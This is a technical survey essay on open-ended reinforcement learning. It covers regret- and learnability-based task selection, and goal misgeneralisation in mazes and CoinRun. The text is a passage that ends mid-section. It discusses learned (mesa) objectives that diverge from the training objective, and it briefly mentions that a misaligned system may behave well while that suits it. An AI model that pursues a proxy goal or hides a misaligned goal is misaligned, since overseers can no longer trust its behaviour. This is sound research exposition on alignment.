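# Outer-loop objectives in open-ended training and the goals agents acquire

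## The two loops of open-ended training and where an objective can sit

Open-ended training is a family of methods for training artificial agents on a continuing stream of new tasks, with no fixed final task. A program generates the tasks, the agent practises on them, and the results help determine the next ones. The designer must specify a reward for the agent, usually a score for choosing tasks, and sometimes a rule for deciding which of many agents to keep. The resulting agent need not pursue any of these, and "pursue" itself needs a careful definition here.

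Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action; a training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Nowadays it is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. A level is one fully specified environment, and the return is the total reward from one attempt at a level, with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ under a reward function $R$ as

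$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ gives at step $t$, when the agent acts in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Their example is a mouse that searches a maze for a piece of cheese. Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese and nothing otherwise. Because of $\gamma$, a shorter path gives a higher return. In most training mazes the cheese is in the same corner. The intended goal is "go to the cheese", but "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training and quite different behaviour in a maze where the cheese is somewhere else.

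### The two loops

The inner loop is ordinary learning. The mouse runs through a batch of mazes, and the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded a good return more likely.

The outer loop decides what the inner loop works on. In one kind of outer loop, a task generator draws the walls and places the cheese, measures how the mouse does, and uses the results to prepare the next batch of levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) develops a class of such methods, called unsupervised environment design (UED), which aim to keep producing levels at the edge of the agent's current ability. The older alternative, domain randomisation, samples levels from a fixed random distribution. Jiang objects that the designer must choose this distribution more or less arbitrarily, and that as the space of possible levels grows, a random draw becomes less likely to produce a level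 the agent can learn from. Some UED methods split the generator's job between a component that builds new levels and one that picks stored levels for replay.

Another kind of outer loop works on agents. It keeps a population of mice, copies some of them with small changes, and discards the rest. The two kinds can run together.

A program that shuffled the walls at random for ever would also produce new mazes for ever, and it seems wrong to call that open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition that rules it out. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer who has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ tries to predict the one at a later time $T$, with an error $\ell(t,T)$. The system is novel if, however far ahead one looks, something harder to predict is still to come:

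$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall T>t'>t:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer when its output is both novel and learnable to that observer. A television showing uniform noise is not novel in this sense, because the observer soon learns the distribution and after that nothing gets harder to predict. If a remote control keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new distribution, the output is novel but not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

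The artifacts may be levels, but they may equally be successive versions of the agent. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its training checkpoints keep surprising a human observer for about a month, after which novelty levels off, so they call AdA finitely open-ended. The definition describes the whole system from outside. It does not require that any component maximise novelty, and it implies nothing about what the agent is after. (It also uses "learnable" for the observer's predictions. Learnability as a score for choosing tasks, which concerns the agent's success rate, is a different quantity.)

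### Five places for an objective

In a training run for the mouse, something that deserves the name of an objective can sit in five places.

The *generator score* ranks candidate mazes. It might be regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the mouse's own, or learnability, which peaks when the mouse succeeds half the time. The *selection criterion* ranks mice, for instance by fitness or by how unusual their behaviour is. The *task reward* is the reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. A *goal description* is part of what the mouse observes, such as the words "find the cheese" or a picture of cheese in the corner of its view. The designer writes these four, but nobody writes the fifth, which is *whatever the trained network computes* when it picks a move. That computation may or may not involve anything that represents cheese, corners or reward.

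Common methods differ in which of these they contain. The table gives the plain form of each method; hybrids fill in the gaps.

| Method | Generator score | Selection criterion | Task reward | Goal description | What the agent computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none, fixed distribution | none | yes | optional | yes |
| UED | yes, often regret | none | yes | optional | yes |
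| Novelty search | none, fixed task | yes, difference from earlier behaviour | none | usually none | yes |
| Self-play with self-written problems | yes, often based on the solver's success rate | none | yes, for a correct answer | yes, the text of the problem | yes |

These quantities act on the mouse by very different routes. Write $w$ for the network's weights, $\Lambda$ for the current distribution over levels and $\eta$ for the step size. An idealised inner-loop update is then

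$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\nabla_w V^R(\pi_w;\Lambda)$$

The task reward $R$ appears in the gradient formula. The generator score enters the formula only through $\Lambda$. It puts high-regret mazes into the batch, but the mouse earns nothing extra for running in them. A selection criterion acts outside the formula, between updates, by copying one set of weights and discarding another. In a purely evolutionary method, this is the only way any objective affects the weights.

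Choosing data can still strongly influence what an agent learns. If the cheese never leaves the corner, no update will penalise a mouse that simply runs to the corner, whatever score the generator uses. A generator that searches for high regret will tend to move the cheese, because a corner-running mouse then does much worse than a better policy would. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that, in the ideal case, maximising return on levels that an adversary picks for high regret amounts to minimising worst-case regret. So the two loops together can optimise for a quantity that the mouse never receives as reward.

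The goal description is an input to the agent, and training teaches the agent to use it only if doing so increases reward. If every maze comes with the words "find the cheese", a mouse that ignores the words scores as well as one that uses them. Using the words increases reward only when they vary from level to level and the reward varies with them, although a network that already understands language might use them anyway.

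A generator can be a neural network too, and gradients from the generator score may well update its weights. These gradients don't update the mouse's weights as long as the mouse and generator are separate networks. If a single model both writes and solves the problems, the weights are shared, and the solver receives the generator score directly as a reward.

### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration that a correct task reward does not determine what an agent pursues. They used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 and everything else is worth 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. When the experimenters then put it at random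 reachable places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Such a failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would show a failure of capability, which is less worrying because such an agent cannot pursue any particular goal effectively. The case also differs from one with a badly written reward, because the reward function in CoinRun was right and the agent scored poorly by it once the coin had moved.

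An agent that ignores the coin and simply runs to the right still collects a fair number of coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would miss the coin, and their trained agent missed it somewhat less often. A later paper, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), reports a baseline that got the coin 55.5% of the time and a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that beat it by only 3.63%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at not dying or getting stuck. That explanation seems sensible, and it leaves little evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin at all.

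In this game, Langosco and colleagues saw far less misgeneralisation when they placed coins randomly in just 2% of training levels. When Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variation. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went there regardless of where the cheese was. When the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner, the mouse still used location as a cue until that region was quite large.

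Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but diverge from it later. Even then, whether the failure occurs depends on what is easier for the network to learn. Proxies are often easier because they are simpler to detect or give more frequent feedback. CoinRun's levels were also generated automatically and varied in other respects, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so training didn't separate getting the coin from reaching the end.

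### What the agent was optimised for, and what it optimises

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) had drawn the underlying distinction two years earlier, between what a system is optimised *to do* and what, if anything, it optimises *for*. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in the bottle, because a human designer searched for a shape that would, but it doesn't optimise for anything because it does no searching itself. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.

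Training can produce a network that uses an objective of its own to choose between possible actions. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this the mesa-objective, though "learned objective" describes it well enough. It is distinct from the base objective, which the training process uses to choose between possible networks. The learned objective only had to give good results in training, so the mouse could be planning routes to the cheese or to the corner. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, yet humans sometimes decide not to have children. It describes the analogy as evocative but says it would not survive intense scrutiny.

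Their framework assumes one base objective, which does not quite fit open-ended training. A task reward and a selection criterion are both used to choose between possible mice, so a run that uses both has two base objectives, which may conflict. A generator score is used to choose between mazes, so it is not a base objective on their definition, however much it affects the outcome. Their term "outer alignment" can also mislead, because it refers to the match between the base objective and what the programmers intended and has no special connection with the outer loop.

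Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming that the reward itself becomes the learned objective. In the policy-gradient methods he had in mind, reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur in similar situations. Suppose the mouse sees cheese on the left, turns left and eats. Training strengthens whatever in the network connected the sight of cheese with the turn. If no thought about reward helped cause the turn, training had no such thought to strengthen. Turner concludes that reward is better understood as a reinforcement schedule than as the encoding of a goal.

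Turner accepts the objection that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as hard for everything that goes along with reward. If the cheese is always in the corner, mice aiming at reward, at cheese and at the corner all score the same, so selection gives no reason to expect the first. This shows that a policy selected for X need not pursue X. It doesn't make reward-seeking improbable, though the essay is easy to read that way. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on the forum LessWrong, later added that reward-seeking is entirely compatible with its main point and that he thought various forms of reward-seeking very likely. Turner conceded in 2025 that language models already know about reward when they start reinforcement learning, so training can reinforce thoughts about it.

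The most substantial reply concerns agents that learn within an episode. An answer in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) uses the example of a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network with no input learns "always left" and keeps pulling left if the levers swap after training. The same algorithm can instead train a recurrent network, which has a memory, with its reward history as input and with the levers swapping during training. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen. The outer algorithm does not model an environment or plan, but the network it produces tracks reward. According to the answer, an algorithm that does not optimise reward can therefore still train a network that does.

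The reply seems logically right, but the five pulls are a worked illustration, not a measurement. The reply also assumes that the agent can see its reward and that the rewarded option keeps changing during training. A mouse that never observes its reward, in mazes where the cheese never moves, gets no practice at adapting to such changes. Whether the reply applies to a given agent therefore depends on what the outer loop has exposed it to.

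### Why "acquired goal" is a behavioural term

From here on, "acquired goal" means the goal that best predicts a trained agent's competent behaviour in new situations. The term makes no claim about whether or how the agent represents that goal. A mouse that plans routes to the corner and a mouse with a bundle of corner-seeking habits have the same acquired goal if they behave alike. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for something close to this, and they warn that any object trivially has one, since even a bottle cap can be said to pursue the behaviour of a bottle cap. The definition here specifies competent behaviour in new situations to exclude such trivial cases.

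Langosco and colleagues formalise the idea. They ask whether an observed path is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents or a mixture of "devices", which are policies that follow a fixed rule. They infer which goal fits best only if the agent mixture is more probable. In a small grid world, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 to a policy that had memorised a path and got lost from a new starting point. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, and it needs a prior over possible goals that is hard to justify.

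*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies two problems with a behavioural definition. An agent may fail at a goal from lack of skill, which looks the same as not having the goal, and a system with a misaligned goal may behave well for as long as that is useful to it. The paper addresses these by probing the network's internal representations alongside the behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that neither behaviour nor mechanism allows goal-directedness to be measured objectively. For most of the small agents in this field, strategic good behaviour is a remote concern, but lack of skill is a real one, which is why the definition requires competence.

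The goal we attribute to an agent always depends on the situations in which someone has tested it. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" described the CoinRun agent's behavior equally well until Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent then went through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future return, assigned its highest value to the position just before the wall. Training on a single reward, for a coin, had produced a policy that moved right and a critic that valued reaching the wall.

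## How regret and learnability choose the training tasks

A generator score affects training only through the mazes in the batch, so its effect depends on which mazes score highly. Research on UED mostly uses regret or learnability, which is $p(1-p)$ for a level that the agent solves with probability $p$. Both are hard to measure, because regret depends on the best achievable return, which is known only for the simplest levels, and measuring $p$ takes many attempts. Most methods have therefore used rough estimates of regret, which often favour levels that true regret would rank low.

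### Why a generator should not minimise return

The simplest adversarial generator receives the negative of the mouse's return as its reward. The lowest return in the cheese maze is zero, and the generator can guarantee this by walling in the cheese. The mouse then learns nothing, because no action leads to a reward, and the generator has no reason to build anything else. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tried this kind of training on a simulated hopping robot, with a generator that applied forces to the robot's joints. They raised the limit on those forces over the first 300 iterations. Once the limit reached its maximum, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

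Regret removes the incentive to do this. On a level $\theta$, with $\pi^*_\theta$ the best policy for that level, it is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=V^R(\pi^*_\theta;\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

In a sealed maze, the best achievable return is zero too, so the regret is zero. Regret is also close to zero in a maze the mouse already runs well. It is high only in a maze where some policy reaches the cheese and the mouse does not.

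The formula needs $\pi^*_\theta$, which is unknown. Dennis and colleagues replaced it with a second agent and called the method PAIRED, for "protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design". One round goes as follows.

1. The generator builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then one obstacle at a time.
2. The agent in training (the protagonist) and a second agent (the antagonist) each attempt the maze several times.
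3. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return gives the estimated regret.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator and the antagonist to raise this difference, and the protagonist to lower it.

Although the protagonist's reward is formally minus the regret, which is also the generator's score, its expected update is the same as it would be with the task reward alone. The antagonist's return doesn't depend on anything the protagonist does in that maze, so subtracting it shifts the rewards for all the protagonist's attempts by the same amount.

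PAIRED also tends to order the mazes by difficulty. If quick solutions earn more, the antagonist does best in simple mazes, so the estimated regret is largest on the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist masters that maze, the generator has to find a harder one. In tests on human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a second hard maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimising generator solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

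Later work makes this result look less impressive. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that PAIRED did about as well as domain randomisation in standard mazes. In its experiments, agents trained on random mazes solved a labyrinth test 51% of the time, so the zero in the 2020 comparison was probably partly due to how that baseline was set up. The paper also identifies a flaw in PAIRED's regret estimate. The antagonist trains on the same mazes as the protagonist. If neither has ever had to fetch a key to open a door, both fail when a maze requires it, the estimated regret is zero, and the generator gets no reward for building more such mazes.

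### What the minimax-regret guarantee covers

The appeal of regret rests largely on a theorem. PAIRED is a game in which one side's gain is the other side's loss, with the protagonist on one side and the generator and antagonist on the other. Dennis and colleagues assume that the game has reached a Nash equilibrium, so that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and that the generator and antagonist are together playing their best joint response. One can then treat that pair as a single player and apply the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games. The protagonist's policy must satisfy

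$$\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi'}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi')$$

where $\Theta$ is the level space. No other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. Decision theorists know this rule from Leonard Savage's work on choice under ignorance. In the same vocabulary, minimising return corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and domain randomisation to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason.

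A second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. The first is that some policy succeeds on all of those levels. The second is that the rewards for success exceed the rewards for failure by a gap wider than the spread within either group. If reaching the cheese always earns between 0.6 and 1 and failing earns 0, the second condition holds, since the gap is 0.6 and the wider spread is 0.4.

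The usual maze benchmark doesn't meet this condition. Mead and colleagues report that its reward falls from nearly 1 for a quick solution to 0.1 for the slowest one that counts. If even the best policy takes a very long time to solve a maze, failing that maze produces little regret, so a minimax-regret policy could in principle give up on such mazes to be quicker on others. Both theorems also describe an equilibrium, which training may never reach.

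### Replaying and editing levels

A generator that learns by reinforcement is hard to train because it places dozens of tiles before receiving a single reward, with little to indicate which tile made the difference. Mead and colleagues add that such generators tend to produce mazes that are too similar.

Prioritised level replay (PLR) finds training levels by random sampling instead of using a learned generator. Some of the time it draws random levels, has the agent attempt them, scores each level from those attempts and stores the high-scoring ones in a buffer. The rest of the time it trains the agent on levels from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those it has not used for a while, whose scores may be out of date because the agent has changed. In standard PLR the agent also learns from its attempts on the new random levels. Robust PLR uses those attempts only for scoring,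 so the agent learns only from levels selected by their scores.

ACCEL adds an editing step to PLR. It takes levels that have scored highly, makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing a wall, and scores the results. Small edits can then gradually turn mazes that were already useful into complicated ones, whereas PLR can only find a complicated maze by generating it at random.

### Two estimates of regret

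PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own attempts. Both common estimates use the value function $V$, a network that trains alongside the policy to predict the return from the current observation $o_t$ onwards. The one-step error of this prediction is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t)$$

which is positive when a step went better than predicted. Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the later errors at each time step, with a decay $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and averages only the sums that come out positive:

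$$A_t=\sum_{j\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^{j}\,\delta_{t+j},\qquad \mathrm{PVL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max(0,A_t)$$

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the predictions with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has ever had on that level:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\right)$$

Suppose the mouse once reached the cheese for a return of 0.9, and its value function now predicts 0.4 throughout a new attempt. MaxMC scores the maze at 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the mouse has never reached the cheese, $R_{\max}$ is zero, so the score is zero or negative. MaxMC therefore correctly gives sealed mazes low scores, but it also gives low scores to solvable mazes that the mouse has never solved, which have the highest true regret.

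A stranger defect of PVL is that it is large when the agent does better than it predicted, whereas one would expect the agent to do worse than predicted on a hard level. Mead and colleagues point this out but concede that the estimate has worked well in practice.

### What the estimates select

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked the estimates against an agent's actual success. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses laser range readings to steer to a goal through cluttered maps. They ran the best agent from PLR with MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate. They then reran the agent on each level and compared the estimates with success rate and with learnability.

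MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its values were so noisy that levels the agent had mastered ranked alongside levels it solved only sometimes. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because it can't predict returns well when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

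An estimate of regret can be accurate without tracking learnability. If success earns 1 and failure 0, regret on a solvable level is roughly $1-p$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so regret is highest where the agent never succeeds and learnability is zero. But a sound estimate should at least fall on solvable levels as success rises. MaxMC, if anything, rose, which is a more serious problem than its failure to track learnability.

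Learnability can be at most 0.25, and over training it averaged 0.01 in the PLR buffer with PVL and 0.02 with MaxMC. The agent already solved the median level 96% of the time in one buffer and 98% in the other. A large random sample of levels, which Rutherford and colleagues scored for a different agent, also had an average learnability of 0.01. The comparison is loose because the agents differ, but it suggests that sorting by estimated regret selected levels that were barely more learnable than random ones.

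### Sampling For Learnability

Their remedy, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), scores levels using the agent's successes instead of a value function. By default, after every 50 updates, it runs the current agent on 5,000 random levels without training it, records its success rate $p$ on each, and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest $p(1-p)$. Training batches then mix levels from this set with new random ones.

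The factor $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and so gives the agent something to reinforce, and $1-p$ is how far the agent's success rate on the level can still rise. Their product is therefore a rough estimate of expected improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier shown, for two simple learning settings, that picking the level with the highest product gives the largest expected gain at each step. The product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is on the level.

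The table compares the two scores, with a reward of 1 for success and no discounting.

| Level | Success rate $p$ | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese reachable, mouse never gets there | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mouse succeeds rarely | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Mouse succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mouse succeeds usually | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Mouse always succeeds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

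Learnability gives up on the second row, which regret values most. In return it needs no knowledge of whether a level is solvable.

Papers in this field usually test agents on a handful of hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues object that these levels are arbitrary and don't test the central claim of robustness to the worst case. They instead sampled 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every one. They then reran each agent on the few per cent of levels where it had done worst, since some of those results would have been bad luck. The score is the average success rate on this second run.

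In JaxNav with a single robot, all the methods did about equally well over the full 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels, over a wide range of cut-offs for what counted as worst. In Minigrid, the standard maze benchmark, most methods were close on the hand-designed levels, and SFL was clearly ahead in the worst case. SFL also led in a version of JaxNav with four robots and in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules change from task to task. Its advantage depends on there being hard levels, though. When the test mazes had half the usual number of walls, all methods scored about the same.

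Rutherford and colleagues also made a comparison that separates regret itself from its estimates. They ran the same procedure with $1-p$ as the score and only solvable levels, which comes close to using true regret. This was the only method that matched SFL in single-robot JaxNav on both the worst-case and the hand-designed tests. It did badly when unsolvable levels were allowed, which makes sense because $1-p$ without a solvability check is equivalent to the return-minimising generator.

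It is less clear how much the exact form of $p(1-p)$ matters. A flat score that gave the same value to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than SFL but still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, so much of the gain seems to come from discarding levels that the agent always or never solves. Moving the score's peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly in JaxNav, and moving it to 0.99 hurt a lot.

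The extra attempts add little time in these simulators, which can run thousands of levels in parallel. A JaxNav run took about 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with ACCEL. The attempts would add more time in a slow simulator. The method also assumes that levels are deterministic and end in either success or failure. This assumption later made the method easy to apply to language models and problems with checkable answers.

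### Newer estimates of regret

Other researchers have tried to repair the estimates. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, break down the regret of a single action into an error in the value estimate, a difference in immediate reward and a difference in future value. PVL, they argue, captures only the error in the value estimate. The difference in future value depends partly on how well the agent could predict what its actions lead to. TRACED therefore trains a separate network to predict the next observation and adds its average error, the average transition-prediction loss (ATPL), to the score:

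$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}=\mathrm{PVL}+\alpha\,\mathrm{ATPL}$$

TRACED also credits a level when training on it seems to help with others, which the paper calls co-learnability. The credit for a level used in cycle $k$ is the average drop in estimated regret, $D_j(k)-D_j(k+1)$, over the levels replayed in the next cycle, where $D_j(k)$ is the latest regret estimate for level $j$ at cycle $k$. This measure is crude because it doesn't separate the contributions of levels that the agent trained on in the same cycle. The paper says that properly calculating each level's share would take too much computation. TRACED ranks levels by estimated regret plus a weighted co-learnability term and otherwise follows ACCEL.

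After 10,000 updates, TRACED solved 22% more test mazes than ACCEL in relative terms and used 6% more computing time. In a two-legged walking task, 14.6% of TRACED's buffer was terrain classed as challenging after 10,000 updates, while ACCEL's buffer had none even after 20,000. On very large mazes, the results are too noisy to show a clear difference (27% ± 23% for TRACED, 20% ± 25% for ACCEL with twice the training).

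It is harder to judge whether the new score is closer to true regret. Cho and colleagues prove that ATPL bounds one component of the future-value difference. In their mazes, dropping ATPL lowered the solve rate from 0.70 to 0.60, and dropping co-learnability lowered it to 0.50. Raising the weight on ATPL a hundredfold lowered it to 0.07. The prediction error seems useful as a small correction, but it is a very poor basis for choosing tasks when it dominates the score.

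Mead and colleagues take a different approach with Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which looks for attempts that went well and then got worse. Suppose the mouse comes within sight of the cheese, its value function predicts 0.8, and it then wanders off to a spot where the prediction is 0.2. In a deterministic maze a better policy could have reached the same promising spot and carried on from there, so the best achievable return is at least what that spot was worth. For a stretch of $n$ steps from time $t$, write

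$$u_j=\sum_{k=t}^{t+j-1}\gamma^{k-t}r_k+\gamma^{j}V(s_{t+j})$$

for the reward collected over $j$ steps plus the predicted value of where the agent then stands. The estimate for that stretch is

$$\hat G^{(n)}_t=\max_{0\le j\le n}u_j-u_n$$

MNA takes a weighted average of this over different lengths $n$ and then averages over the whole attempt. A learned value function can assign too high a value to a sealed maze, so MNA sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. Like learnability, it therefore also gives zero to solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent.

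The paper compares these scores in ordinary mazes, in mazes where a locked door may block the way until the agent fetches a key, and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. It also introduces DEGen, a learned generator that fills in each square only when the agent is about to see it, so the generator gets feedback on its choices much sooner. The figures are average solve rates on hand-designed test levels over eight runs.

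| Method and score | Maze | Maze with key and door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

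The middle column shows results on mazes that need the key, which are a small fraction of random mazes. On these, PLR with either of the older estimates did worse than training on random levels with no selection. Evidently, a bad score can steer training away from the levels that matter. MNA corrects this, and SFL falls well short of MNA.

Sokoban is an exception to this pattern. MaxMC beat MNA by a wide margin under ACCEL, and SFL solved almost nothing. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are probably already hard. Mead and colleagues conjecture that MaxMC's preference for easier levels helps in such a domain. If so, the best estimate depends on what random levels in the domain are like.

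DEGen performed poorly when its generator directly optimised a flawed estimate of regret. With PVL or MaxMC as the generator's reward, it did no better than domain randomisation and usually did worse. With MNA, it performed best on larger key-and-door mazes (0.80 on a 21-by-21 grid, against 0.43 for PLR with MNA), although it took about four times as long to train.

### When regret cannot fall any further

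Choosing training tasks by regret can halt learning even when regret is measured perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. A mouse reaches a junction with the goal on the left or the right and nothing to indicate which. It earns 1 for turning the correct way and −1 for turning the wrong way. It can only guess, so it averages 0 at best, whereas a policy made for that particular maze would earn 1. The mouse's regret is therefore 1, and practice cannot reduce it.

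If the generator can also produce ordinary mazes in which success earns 0.9, regret on those mazes can't exceed 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore ends up producing only T-mazes, with the goal on each side half the time. The mouse may never learn to run an ordinary maze, but the guarantee still holds because its worst-case regret is as low as possible. Many policies have the same worst-case regret, and minimax regret gives no reason to prefer the more capable ones.

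In one experiment, an agent chooses among 64 levers, only one of which is correct. It can see which one on some levels but not on others, where the rewards are ten times as large. Robust PLR with exact regret trained the agent almost entirely on the hidden-answer levels, where it guessed correctly about 1 time in 64, the best possible rate. The agent then failed on the levels that displayed the answer.

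Learnability may not avoid this problem either. A mouse that guesses at the T-junction succeeds half the time, so each T-maze gets the highest possible learnability score even though the mouse has nothing left to learn.

Beukman and colleagues' solution is to play the regret game in rounds. The first round is the ordinary game. Afterwards they set aside the levels that the generator used and freeze the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise on them, where a situation is the full history of the agent's observations and actions. The next round uses the remaining levels, and the agent may change its behaviour only in situations that are not frozen. The rounds continue until every level has been set aside. They call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax-regret policy and prove that each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and cannot raise the worst regret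 on the rest.

Their practical algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a few successive PLR buffers. It runs each buffer for a fixed number of steps and rejects levels that the agent could not tell apart from those in earlier buffers. In the lever game, ReMiDi matched PLR on the hidden-answer levels and made no mistakes on the others. In a simulated walking task that also included unlearnable levels, a four-legged robot averaged a return of 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with robust PLR.

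Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they built these experiments to contain regret that cannot be reduced. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories are possible on which levels, which is easy to compute in a toy maze but may be impractical elsewhere. They note that stalled learning has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to consistently pick out the levels with the highest regret, so better estimates could make the problem more common.

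## Whether choosing tasks by regret or learnability exposes a wrong goal

So far the mouse has failed mazes for lack of skill, but it can also fail because it is heading for the wrong place. A mouse that runs to the corner while the cheese lies by the far wall loses as much return as a mouse that got lost, so its regret is just as high. A generator that searches for high regret should therefore find mazes in which a wrong goal lowers return, even if the designer doesn't know what the wrong goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized this idea as a theorem and tested it in three small environments.

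### Levels that separate two goals

Write the intended goal as a reward function $R$ and the proxy goal as another, $\tilde R$. Training only ever uses $R$. A level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than a constant $C$. If the proxy is reaching the corner and the intended goal is reaching the cheese, a maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, because the shortest path to one is also the shortest path to the other. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

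The definition is deliberately one-sided. It covers whether training on the level could penalize a corner-seeking mouse, not how well a cheese-seeking mouse would do at reaching corners. A level is distinguishing if even one corner-seeking policy does badly on it, so a particular corner-seeker may still do fine there if the cheese happens to lie on its way. If walls seal off the cheese, every policy earns nothing and is therefore optimal, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

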